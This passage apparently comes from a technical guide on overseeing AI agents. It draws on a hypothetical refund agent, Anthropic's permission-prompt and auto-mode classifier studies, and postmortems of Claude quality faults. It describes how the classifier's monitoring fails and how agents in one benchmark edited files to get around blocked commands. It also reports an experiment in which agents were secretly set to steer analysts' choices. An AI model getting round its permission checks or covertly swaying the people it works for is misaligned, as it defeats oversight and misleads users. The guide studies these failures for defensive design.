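This takes about 110 hours, less than the ten-second prompts take. Most of the time goes to payments, because the agent can lose money irreversibly on them and a support employee can recognise a mistake. The harness should hold a payment if the delivery record contradicts the claim, the customer has had unusually many refunds, or a substitute model handled the case. It should also hold every refund near $2,000, since even a small chance of error at that amount justifies ten minutes of review.

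The cap applies to the whole order because a limit on each payment wouldn't stop three refunds of $80 on one blender. The cap also protects the retailer when a reviewer is tired or a flag fails. Approving changes takes little work and can prevent the same mistake in hundreds of cases. The random sample is meant to find errors that no flag was designed to catch. It will miss many individual wrong refusals, so customers who dispute a refusal should be able to reach a person.

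Reviewers of held payments need a screen that shows more than "unwanted item, refund due". Hossain and colleagues designed one that quotes the user's original restriction, identifies the exact action and states its combined effect, with links to the supporting records. People using it approved 24% of unsafe requests, compared with 55% for those using a conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts rather than from arranging them better. For the blender, the screen could quote the rule on sale items above the sentence "This item was in the clearance sale, and the payment would refund its full price." If the sale record is missing, the screen should show that it is missing, because a reviewer might otherwise assume that the item was sold at full price.

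The retailer can change which 500 cases it selects as results come in. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements only after an agent has demonstrated its reliability. If a flag keeps selecting ordinary $200 refunds with an error rate below 2.5%, the retailer can drop it and spend the time on another flag. It should restore the flag after a change of model or router, because the earlier results came from a different system.

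## Testing whether human review catches errors

The retailer's plan assumes that support employees catch 80% of the wrong refunds they review. Most of the savings depend on that figure, which nobody has measured. In August 2026, Anthropic published a measurement showing that people did badly at a much quicker kind of review, responding to permission prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code.

### One dangerous command per session

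Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was of interest.

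The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated substitute for the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so this decline is a difference between people who faced it early and others who faced it late. Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, some of the decline may come from differences between the testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

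Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six (5.2%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so using both checks would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked. At that rate they would have caught about 17 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too. With so few cases, the testers' true catch rate on the missed commands could be from about 2% to 11%, but even at 11% a person would be a weak second check.

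The table also shows a risk of letting people overrule the software. Testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode blocked, so letting them lift a block with a click would have removed most of the protection. But the testers saw no warning that anything had been blocked, and an explanation might have changed many of their answers.

### What a low catch rate does to the refund agent

If reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, the rule for when a check pays puts the error rate at which reviewing a $200 refund is worthwhile at 4 ÷ (0.136 × 200), or 14.7%, up from 2.5%. If they catch 5%, as testers did late in a session, the threshold is 40%.

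The retailer planned to review 500 flagged payments a month, 100 of them wrong. If reviewers caught 13.6% of the wrong payments, they would stop about 14 instead of 80, and the monthly gain would fall from $14,000 to about $700. If they caught only 5%, the retailer would lose $1,000 a month on the reviews. Reviewing all 10,000 cases would cost $40,000 and, if reviewers caught 13.6% of the errors, prevent about $9,200 in losses.

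By the same rule, a review pays for itself only if its catch rate is at least *c* ÷ (*p* × *L*). For the flagged payments, this minimum is 4 ÷ (0.2 × 200), or 10%. It rises to 59% if every case is reviewed, because the error rate is then only 3.4%.

The retailer has to measure its own support employees' catch rate, because none of this predicts how they will do. They have ten minutes and an order record, whereas people usually answer a permission prompt in seconds. Catch rates also depend heavily on what reviewers can see, as Hossain and colleagues found with the screen they designed.

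### How far to trust the study

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it did not report how often testers refused safe commands. That figure matters because a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%, as would a classifier that blocked every command. Anthropic has measured auto mode's false alarms elsewhere, but not in this study.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would be at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have sensibly assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting, so approving a deletion there isn't the same mistake as approving one on a live database. Real users also know what they want the agent to do, which the testers didn't. The 5.2% is therefore a poor guide to how much an attentive user's review would add to the software.

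Other features of the study should have helped them. The commands were clearly dangerous, and people who know they are being evaluated often take more care.

Higher stakes might improve human review less than one would expect. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes research by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro in which 3,132 people answered hard questions with deliberately wrong AI suggestions and could always say they didn't know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. Answering quiz questions differs from approving commands, but the result is evidence against the idea that testers would have done fine with money at stake.

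Anthropic also took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the work. For example, someone changing a production database, where mistakes do more damage, might well prefer manual approval.

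Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the human half of the experiment. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, found it entirely believable that people click through constant prompts. He noted that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm, which would make the quality of the approvals matter less.

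The study is good evidence that a routine prompt is a weak safeguard, because even if people had caught three times as many of the dangerous commands, most would still have run. It is much weaker evidence about how well people review a few cases when they have time and the right records.

### How auto mode stands in for the approver

Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. According to Anthropic, Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and narrow commands that the user has permitted in advance. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect them through version control. It suspends broader permissions, such as permission to run any Python script, because these would let the most damaging commands run unchecked. The classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes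 to files elsewhere on the computer.

It works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. In March, Anthropic reported tests on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4% of them.

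The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, and the share the software missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. Because 17% is only about nine actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some of the cases were collected because an employee had refused the action, so people do sometimes catch overreach.

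The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive excuse can't sway the verdict, and the results that tools return, because these may contain hostile instructions. A retailer that copied this design would miss the mistaken refund for the blender from the clearance sale, because the customer asks for a refund, the agent proposes one, and the sale record is in a tool result that the classifier never receives. A line of ordinary code that compares the order with the refund policy would catch the mistake.

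When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if there is no user interface. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover". A user who returns after two hours needs to see the blocked attempts as well as the next request.

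In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared project.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness independently. It used 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which skip the classifier, and agents sometimes edited a file to get the effect of a command that wasn't available. Among the 160 actions the classifier did examine, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The tasks were deliberately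 ambiguous and the test dates from April, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's.

Auto mode therefore handles plainly dangerous commands well but does poorly when the right decision depends on what the user meant, which the user can often clarify in one sentence. A sensible division would have software stop recognisable dangers and the agent ask a person only when the instructions leave real doubt about what they allow.

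Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and wrote in March that auto mode was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" there. The study doesn't contradict this, because it measured ordinary clicking rather than careful review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer article on Anthropic's product blog, describes engineers who already work this way. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Reserving human review for a few sessions should make it easier to stay alert, but nobody has measured how many errors these engineers catch.

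Fewer users now face the choice. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default. Non-interactive runs, agents built with Anthropic's development kit and the configuration for US health-privacy rules still started in manual mode.

### Why reviewers stop noticing

Approval fatigue means that people stop paying close attention to what they approve because they have to approve so much. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March post and 97% according to its August one. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had either switched the permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Turning off prompts saves a little annoyance, but the user may forget having done it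 long before a dangerous command comes up.

The problem is worse when errors are rare. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia points out that an AI system may work reliably for months, so employees learn that checking rarely changes anything. Their employer still expects them to step in when it fails. About 97 of every 100 cases in the refund agent's random sample will be correct, so a reviewer who approves them all without reading will be right about 97% of the time.

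People also don't have time to read everything. The same article describes a study of Anthropic's own staff, in which the company estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produced.

Automation bias can affect people who have plenty of time and expertise. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment from October 2026 in which 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms. Each analyst had to make four choices between two reasonable methods. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favour one method, picked at random, without distorting the data. The analysts chose the favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

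Analysts who already had a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other method, and in 6% when it agreed with them. In their written answers, 77% reused the agent's arguments at least once, but 15% credited the AI. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Asking reviewers whether they think for themselves therefore can't replace testing them.

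Both methods were defensible and a good argument is a fair reason to change one's mind, so following the agent was not a mistake here. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* adds that Anthropic itself noted the limits of using a single task and agents configured to take sides. The effect on the final recommendation was much weaker and, as TecnoAndroid reports, fell short of conventional statistical significance in the main analysis. The experiment shows that an agent's preference can carry over into an expert's decision, which is a problem for a reviewer whose job is to notice when that preference is wrong.

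Lost skill takes longer to repair than fatigue, which can pass after a break. Mitchell and colleagues build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. A support employee who has only approved refunds for a year may no longer know the warranty terms well enough to notice that the agent has misread them, and a new employee may never learn the terms at all.

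The evidence that people lose skills when they oversee agents is still thin. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on earlier automation, developers' accounts of feeling distant from code they must review, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay study is weak evidence about whether an employee can still spot a bad refund. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as a longer plan unfolds. That is a good reason to expect the problem to be harder, but it doesn't establish how quickly people lose the skill.

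Poor review can also affect later decisions. If a company trains its agent on approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept. Managers can make a similar mistake when they use approval rates to decide what an agent may do alone, because a high rate doesn't show whether the agent is reliable or the reviewers are inattentive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practice guide, repeats one practitioner's suggestion to let an agent do a type of action alone once people approve about 95% of its proposals unchanged, but notes that the threshold wasn't derived from measurements. Claude Code users already approve 97% of prompts, and the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

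### Can people do the job at all?

Laws and company policies often require oversight without addressing whether a person can provide it. Ben Green criticised such policies in 2022. Gaube and colleagues cite him in arguing that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. Mitchell and colleagues cite him in observing that governance frameworks list what overseers must do but barely address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

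Whoever relies on human review should have to show that it works. If the retailer releases the refund agent because "a person checks the payments", it should be able to show how many bad payments that person stops. Without that evidence, the review may make the system less safe by giving managers a reason to raise the payment cap or skip an automated check.

This isn't an argument for removing people. Several of the changes that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit the refund agent.

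One method is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. The employee would read the claim, the order and the rule, choose "pay" or "refuse", and only then see the agent's proposal. This takes away the easy option of agreeing. But the analysts in Anthropic's experiment often abandoned their first preference, so the harness should keep the first answer and send disagreements to a second employee rather than ask the first to reconsider.

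They also suggest grouping related actions so that a person judges a complete piece of work, and having software handle whatever needs no judgement. If code checks for duplicate payments, the employee can spend the ten minutes deciding whether the photograph shows a cracked blender.

Breaks and rotation should help with fatigue, but they can't make up for a bad screen. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so rested testers might still have missed most of them.

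Employees should regularly do the underlying task without AI to preserve their skill. For example, each of five employees could decide 20 refund requests a month from the original records, without seeing the agent's proposal. If these were the 100 random cases the team already reads, the practice would take no extra time and would also produce independent decisions to compare with the agent's.

Reviewers may not like these changes. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them over-rely on AI, so reviewers in a satisfaction survey would probably give the higher rating to the screen that allows over-reliance.

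### Seeding known errors

The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch errors is to plant some, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. They also suggest less direct signs of trouble, such as review times falling while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise. A missed canary is much stronger evidence of a problem than shorter reviews, which might only mean that an employee has become quicker.

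There is little research on how well such audits work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends auditing human approval steps for effectiveness but lists no strong evidence for the practice. The test still takes little enough effort to be worth running.

The retailer should base its planted cases on mistakes the agent has made or plausibly could make. It could copy old cases, remove the customers' details and change one fact, so that the blender comes from a clearance sale or the customer has already had a replacement. The planted cases should look like the rest of the queue and appear on the same screen. The retailer also needs to include refunds that somebody has confirmed are valid, to measure how often reviewers block good ones.

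The payment tool must recognise the planted cases and never send money or messages for them, whatever the reviewer decides. It should still record whether it would have paid, because a rejection that fails to stop a payment is as bad as an approval.

Suppose the retailer adds 25 planted errors and 25 known valid refunds to the 500 flagged payments each month. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about eight hours and cost about $200. The share of wrong cases in the queue would stay close to 20%, which matters because reviewers may look harder if errors suddenly become common. If reviewers caught 80 of the 100 errors planted over four months, their true catch rate would probably be within eight percentage points of 80%.

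To measure the effect of workload, the retailer should randomly assign each planted error to a position in a shift, for example with half among the first ten cases and half after the thirtieth. If reviewers caught 44 of the 50 early errors and 31 of the 50 late ones, the average of 75% would look close to the plan, but detection would have fallen from 88% to 62%. With 50 errors in each group, the test can detect a drop of that size but would often miss a drop of ten points.

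The result should lead to a change in the design, and the pattern of misses suggests which one.

| Pattern | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more errors late in a shift | Fatigue | Fewer cases in a row, with other work in between |
| Reviewers miss one kind of error at any hour | The screen lacks a record, or staff don't know the rule | Show the record, train staff or have software make the check |
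| Reviewers catch errors but block many valid refunds | The refund policy is unclear, or staff expect a trap | Clarify the policy and plant fewer errors |
| Reviewers catch only what the automated checks already catch | The human check adds little | Spend the time on cases that the checks pass |
| Reviewers miss most errors of every kind | People can't do this job as designed | Redesign the review, and rely on limits and delays until a new test succeeds |

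The retailer can detect the fourth pattern only by running its automated checks on the same planted errors and counting how many errors both they and the reviewer catch, as in the table of Anthropic's results. If the software already catches every error the reviewer finds, the retailer is paying the reviewer for protection it already has, even if the reviewer catches 70% of errors.

The retailer should tell employees that it plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Secret tests could damage trust, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers may later use to judge performance. They also warn that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. If every planted case involves a clearance sale, for example, reviewers will soon look for little else. The retailer should change the errors regularly, report results for the team as a whole,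 and use those results to adjust breaks, training and screens, but not pay.

Telling staff about the planted errors may make them more alert. If it does, the measured rate applies only while the planting continues. The retailer should therefore keep a few planted errors in the queue permanently and repeat the full test whenever the screen, the workload or the model changes.

If reviewers are still below the 10% break-even rate on flagged payments after a redesign, the review costs more than it saves. The retailer should then stop paying for the review and lower the cap on automatic refunds until it has a check that works.

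## Tracing a fault to the component that caused it

Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises from 3.4% to 6.4% in one week. During that week, the software firm rewrote the agent's instructions, the large model's developer updated its servers, and two new employees started reviewing held payments. Any of these changes could have caused the increase, and so could one that nobody at the retailer knows about. The software firm can find the cause only if it has a record of how the system handled each refund.

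### What to record

A trace is the ordered record of inputs, routing choices, messages, tool calls, results and approvals in one run. To diagnose a fault, an engineer compares the traces of good and bad runs and looks for differences in the system as well as in the cases it handled. The trace therefore needs to include versions and settings along with the conversation.

| What to record | In the refund agent | What an engineer can check with it |
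|---|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Large model requested, substitute answered | Whether the errors come from fallbacks |
| Versions of the instructions and harness | Refund rules of 3 May, harness 4.2 | Whether the errors began with a release |
| Route | Router's score, threshold, reason for any switch, the developer's ID for the response | Whether one route has most of the errors |
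| Settings | Reasoning effort, maximum length of a reply | Whether somebody changed a default |
| Context removed | Order history cut to the last three purchases | Whether the model received the fact it missed |
| Tool calls and results | Lookup returned "clearance sale" | Whether the tool or the model was wrong |
| Approvals and effects | Who approved, what their screen displayed, the ledger entry | Whether the reviewer could have noticed, and whether money moved |

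Engineers can easily overlook context that the harness removed, because the conversation log still looks complete. If the harness drops the older half of a long chat to save money, an engineer may see a customer's message in the log and wonder why the model ignored it, even though the model never received it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, also recommends recording checkpoints, rollback targets and changes of state, which engineers need to rerun a case or undo it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes standard formats for software logs, covers much of the rest. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the response, and for the amount of text read from a cache. But the standard is still in development, and its April 2026 list of fields for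 a model call has none for reasoning effort. A builder who relied on that list alone would have missed one of the faults described below.

A full trace of a refund contains the customer's address, purchases and perhaps a photograph of their kitchen. OpenTelemetry warns that message content is likely to include personal data, so it makes recording that content opt-in. But without the content, nobody can rerun the case or see what the model misread.

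The retailer can keep the versions, settings and routes for every case, since these fields reveal little about the customer. It could store the messages and tool results separately for a few months, let only a few engineers open them, and keep them longer for disputed refunds and the 100 cases its staff review each month. A customer may not notice a wrong refusal until the next card statement arrives, so two weeks would be too short. (The law sets a longer minimum for some systems.)

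### Three serving faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the servers and software that run the models. Anthropic runs its models on three kinds of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), so two people who ask the same model a question may get answers from different kinds of hardware.

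| Fault | Dates | Models | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | From 5 August, fix deployed from 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often for the rest of a conversation |
| Corrupted output | 25 to 28 August, for Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code |
| Compiler fault | From 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) until 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The same prompt could work once and fail the next time |

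The misrouting sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine load-balancing change that unintentionally misrouted more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

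A customer's own trace would not have revealed this, because the model that answered was Sonnet 4, as requested, and only Anthropic could see which servers it ran on.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output by occasionally giving a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) that should hardly ever appear. This was the easiest of the three faults to recognise, because a Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is clearly wrong.

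The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the model's options, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a different fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Without the workaround, this method returned completely wrong results for certain configurations. Whether the fault appeared could depend on unrelated operations or on whether debugging tools were switched on.

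Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not examine the failures they were trying to reproduce. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

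Specific examples from users helped Anthropic separate the faults. For the compiler fault, engineers reduced the problem to a few lines of code that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Because only the hardware differed, they could tell where to look for the cause.

An early public notice, which Willison quoted, described a single fault in Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours and ended on 28 August. The notice was accurate about that model, but Sonnet 4 continued to produce corrupted output for several more days, and its misrouting soon got much worse. A Sonnet user who read the notice could have wrongly concluded that their problem was imaginary.

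### Three product changes in 2026

The next spring, users complained that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) again reported three causes, but this time all were in the product around the model. Anthropic confirmed early that the API and the servers behind it were unaffected, which ruled out a repeat of the 2025 faults.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default, and on 7 April Anthropic restored high effort. The software had worked as intended, but Anthropic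 had misjudged what users wanted and learned this from their reports.

The second change had a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the harness was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. From 26 March, it instead cleared the reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated clearing also prevented the harness from reusing cached text, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

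This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the staff's daily use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and the fix came on 10 April. A trace of removed context and cache use on each turn would probably have shortened the search, because the same repeated clearing would have appeared in the trace of every affected session.

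Anthropic described the affected sessions as a corner case. Willison (2026), commenting on the postmortem, wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Testing only new sessions would miss a fault that some users encounter every day.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers measured the effect of each line in the instructions by removing lines and running a broader set of evaluations, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

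Users had done some of the diagnosis themselves. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from reading before editing to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. The symptoms fit the causes Anthropic later confirmed, although its postmortem doesn't verify every claim in the audit. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that one change had hidden the reasoning from the display without reducing it. Anyone measuring reasoning from logs therefore needs to check whether the logs still include it.

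### Why the causes were hard to separate

An outage is much easier to find than a drop in answer quality. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a status notice, reports that engineers had identified the cause of a rise in errors by 10:34 on 27 November and deployed a fix by 10:40. Software can count failed requests because they produce error codes, but a poor answer returns the same success code as a good one.

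Overlapping faults also make a correct fix look like a failure. When Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April, the bug that discarded reasoning remained for three more days. A user who noticed no improvement on 8 April could reasonably have concluded that effort was never the problem. The brevity instruction followed six days after the bug fix, and the same user may then have concluded that nothing had worked.

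Each fault also affected different people at different times, so their complaints contradicted one another. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who makes 50 independent requests has a 33% chance (1 − 0.992^50) of encountering the fault at least once. Among 1,000 such users, about 331 would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one, which they could easily dismiss as bad luck.

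But the requests weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. In the extreme case, where each user's 50 requests all stay on one server, only 8 of the 1,000 users would encounter the fault, but all 50 answers each of them received would come from the wrong kind of server. The total would still be 400 misrouted requests, the same as if the requests were independent. With sticky routing, a few people insist that the model is broken while everyone else finds it normal, and a company could easily mistake those few for chronic complainers.

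In 2026, Anthropic's staff often used builds of Claude Code that differed from the public one, so their daily use was poor evidence of what customers were experiencing. Anthropic has since promised that more staff will use the exact public build. The retailer would have the same problem if its managers tried the refund agent only in a test version with last month's instructions.

### How many runs a comparison needs

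Model outputs vary even when nobody has changed anything. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a coding benchmark and found that a score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they used. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

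The machines used for testing can also affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the model, harness and tasks the same and changed only the computing resources available to the agent. The score was 6 points higher with unlimited resources than with the tightest limits. The report recommends scepticism about leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the setups match. The brevity instruction changed scores by about 3 points, so it isn't surprising that earlier tests missed the effect.

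The number of runs needed depends on the size of the drop. Let *p*₁ be the old success rate and *p*₂ the new one. If every run is independent, the number of runs per version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good versions will appear to differ one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real drop of this size four times out of five. For a drop from 70% to 67%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4311 ÷ 0.0009, or about 3,760 runs per version. With 500 runs per version, a team would detect the drop only about 17% of the time.

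Testing the refund agent takes fewer cases because its success rate is higher and therefore varies less. The firm needs about 810 cases per version to detect the fall from 96.6% to 93.6%. Somebody has to establish the right answer for each case, and at $4 a review, two separate sets of 810 would cost about $6,500.

Running both versions on the same cases requires less testing. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing the results case by case. The test uses only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest don't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each should be right in about half of these cases.

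If the versions disagree on a share *s* of cases, and the drop is *d*, the test needs about 7.85 × (*s* − *d*²) ÷ *d*² cases. In the coding tests by Liu and Han, a plain rerun changed about 13% of outcomes on hard tasks, so 15% is a reasonable guess for *s*. Detecting a 3-point drop then requires about 1,300 tasks, each run once with both versions, rather than 3,760 tasks per version. In a typical result, only the old version would solve 117 of the tasks and only the new one would solve 78. Two equally good versions would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

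Kübler and colleagues tested their method on models answering benchmark questions, where reruns vary less than they do for agents. Rerunning an identical model changed 1.3% of its scores, and moving it to other software or hardware changed up to 2.8%, with no real loss of quality. They suggest dropping questions whose score never changes over repeated runs, which almost halved one large test. Fewer questions will qualify for removal when an agent's results vary widely between runs.

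None of this helps much if the fault affects only a small share of requests. Suppose misrouting lowers the success rate from 70% to 50% on the 0.8% of requests it affects (Anthropic didn't publish the real drop). The overall rate then falls by only 0.16 points, which would take about 1.3 million runs per version to detect. If the engineer can send test cases directly to each type of server, about 90 on each would be enough. Recording which type of server handled each request therefore helps more than almost any increase in the number of runs.

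### From a complaint to a cause

The firm should first split the refund agent's errors by route and version. It should use error rates rather than counts, because the small model handles 80% of the cases and might produce most of the errors even when it works well. It should also compare each route's error rate with that route's past rate rather than with the other route's, because the large model gets the harder cases.

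Suppose the small model still gets 3% of its cases wrong, but the large model's error rate has risen from 5% to 20%. The small model's 240 errors and the large model's 400 add up to 640, or 6.4% of 10,000, which accounts for the whole increase. The new reviewers are unlikely to be the cause, because they would probably have let more errors through on both routes. The split by model has to cover subtasks as well. InfoQ reports complaints from users that Claude Code handed work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs.

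Next, the engineer replays saved cases while changing one component at a time. The harness supplies the tool results from the original trace, so the order record is the same as in the original run, and the payment tool runs in test mode. If the changed agent looks up a record that the original didn't, the engineer also needs a copy of the database from that date. About 70 cases per version are enough to detect a drop of 15 points.

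The saved cases should include successes as well as failures. Some failed cases will succeed on a second try by chance, so replaying only failures would make almost any change look like a fix. Rerunning the cases on the unchanged system shows how much of the improvement is due to chance.

| Instructions | Large model | Success on hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| New | Current servers | 80% |
| Old | Current servers | 95% |
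| New | Another developer's model | 81% |

In this hypothetical example, restoring the old instructions fixes the problem and changing the model does not. The engineer can then remove the new lines one by one. Perhaps the firm had added "Consult no more than three records per case" to save money, and the agent had stopped opening the warranty terms. Easy cases rarely need those terms, which would explain why the small model's results did not change.

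Removing lines one at a time can produce false alarms. If the engineer tests 40 harmless lines at the 5% significance level, about two will appear to matter, so any suspect line needs a second test on new cases. Removing half of the lines at a time is faster if only one is at fault, but it can mislead when lines interact. Anthropic found that its brevity instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes". To check for this, the engineer should try both removing the suspect line from the new version and adding it to the old one. If only the removal makes a difference, the line is probably harmful only in combination with another change.

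Rolling back means restoring the previous version for everyone. If the agent is losing money, the firm should do this before it knows the cause, as long as it keeps the traces and a copy of the faulty version. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there anyway. That was a sensible precaution, though it did not establish whether Sonnet 4 had ever had the fault. A rollback also can't show which part of a release caused the fault.

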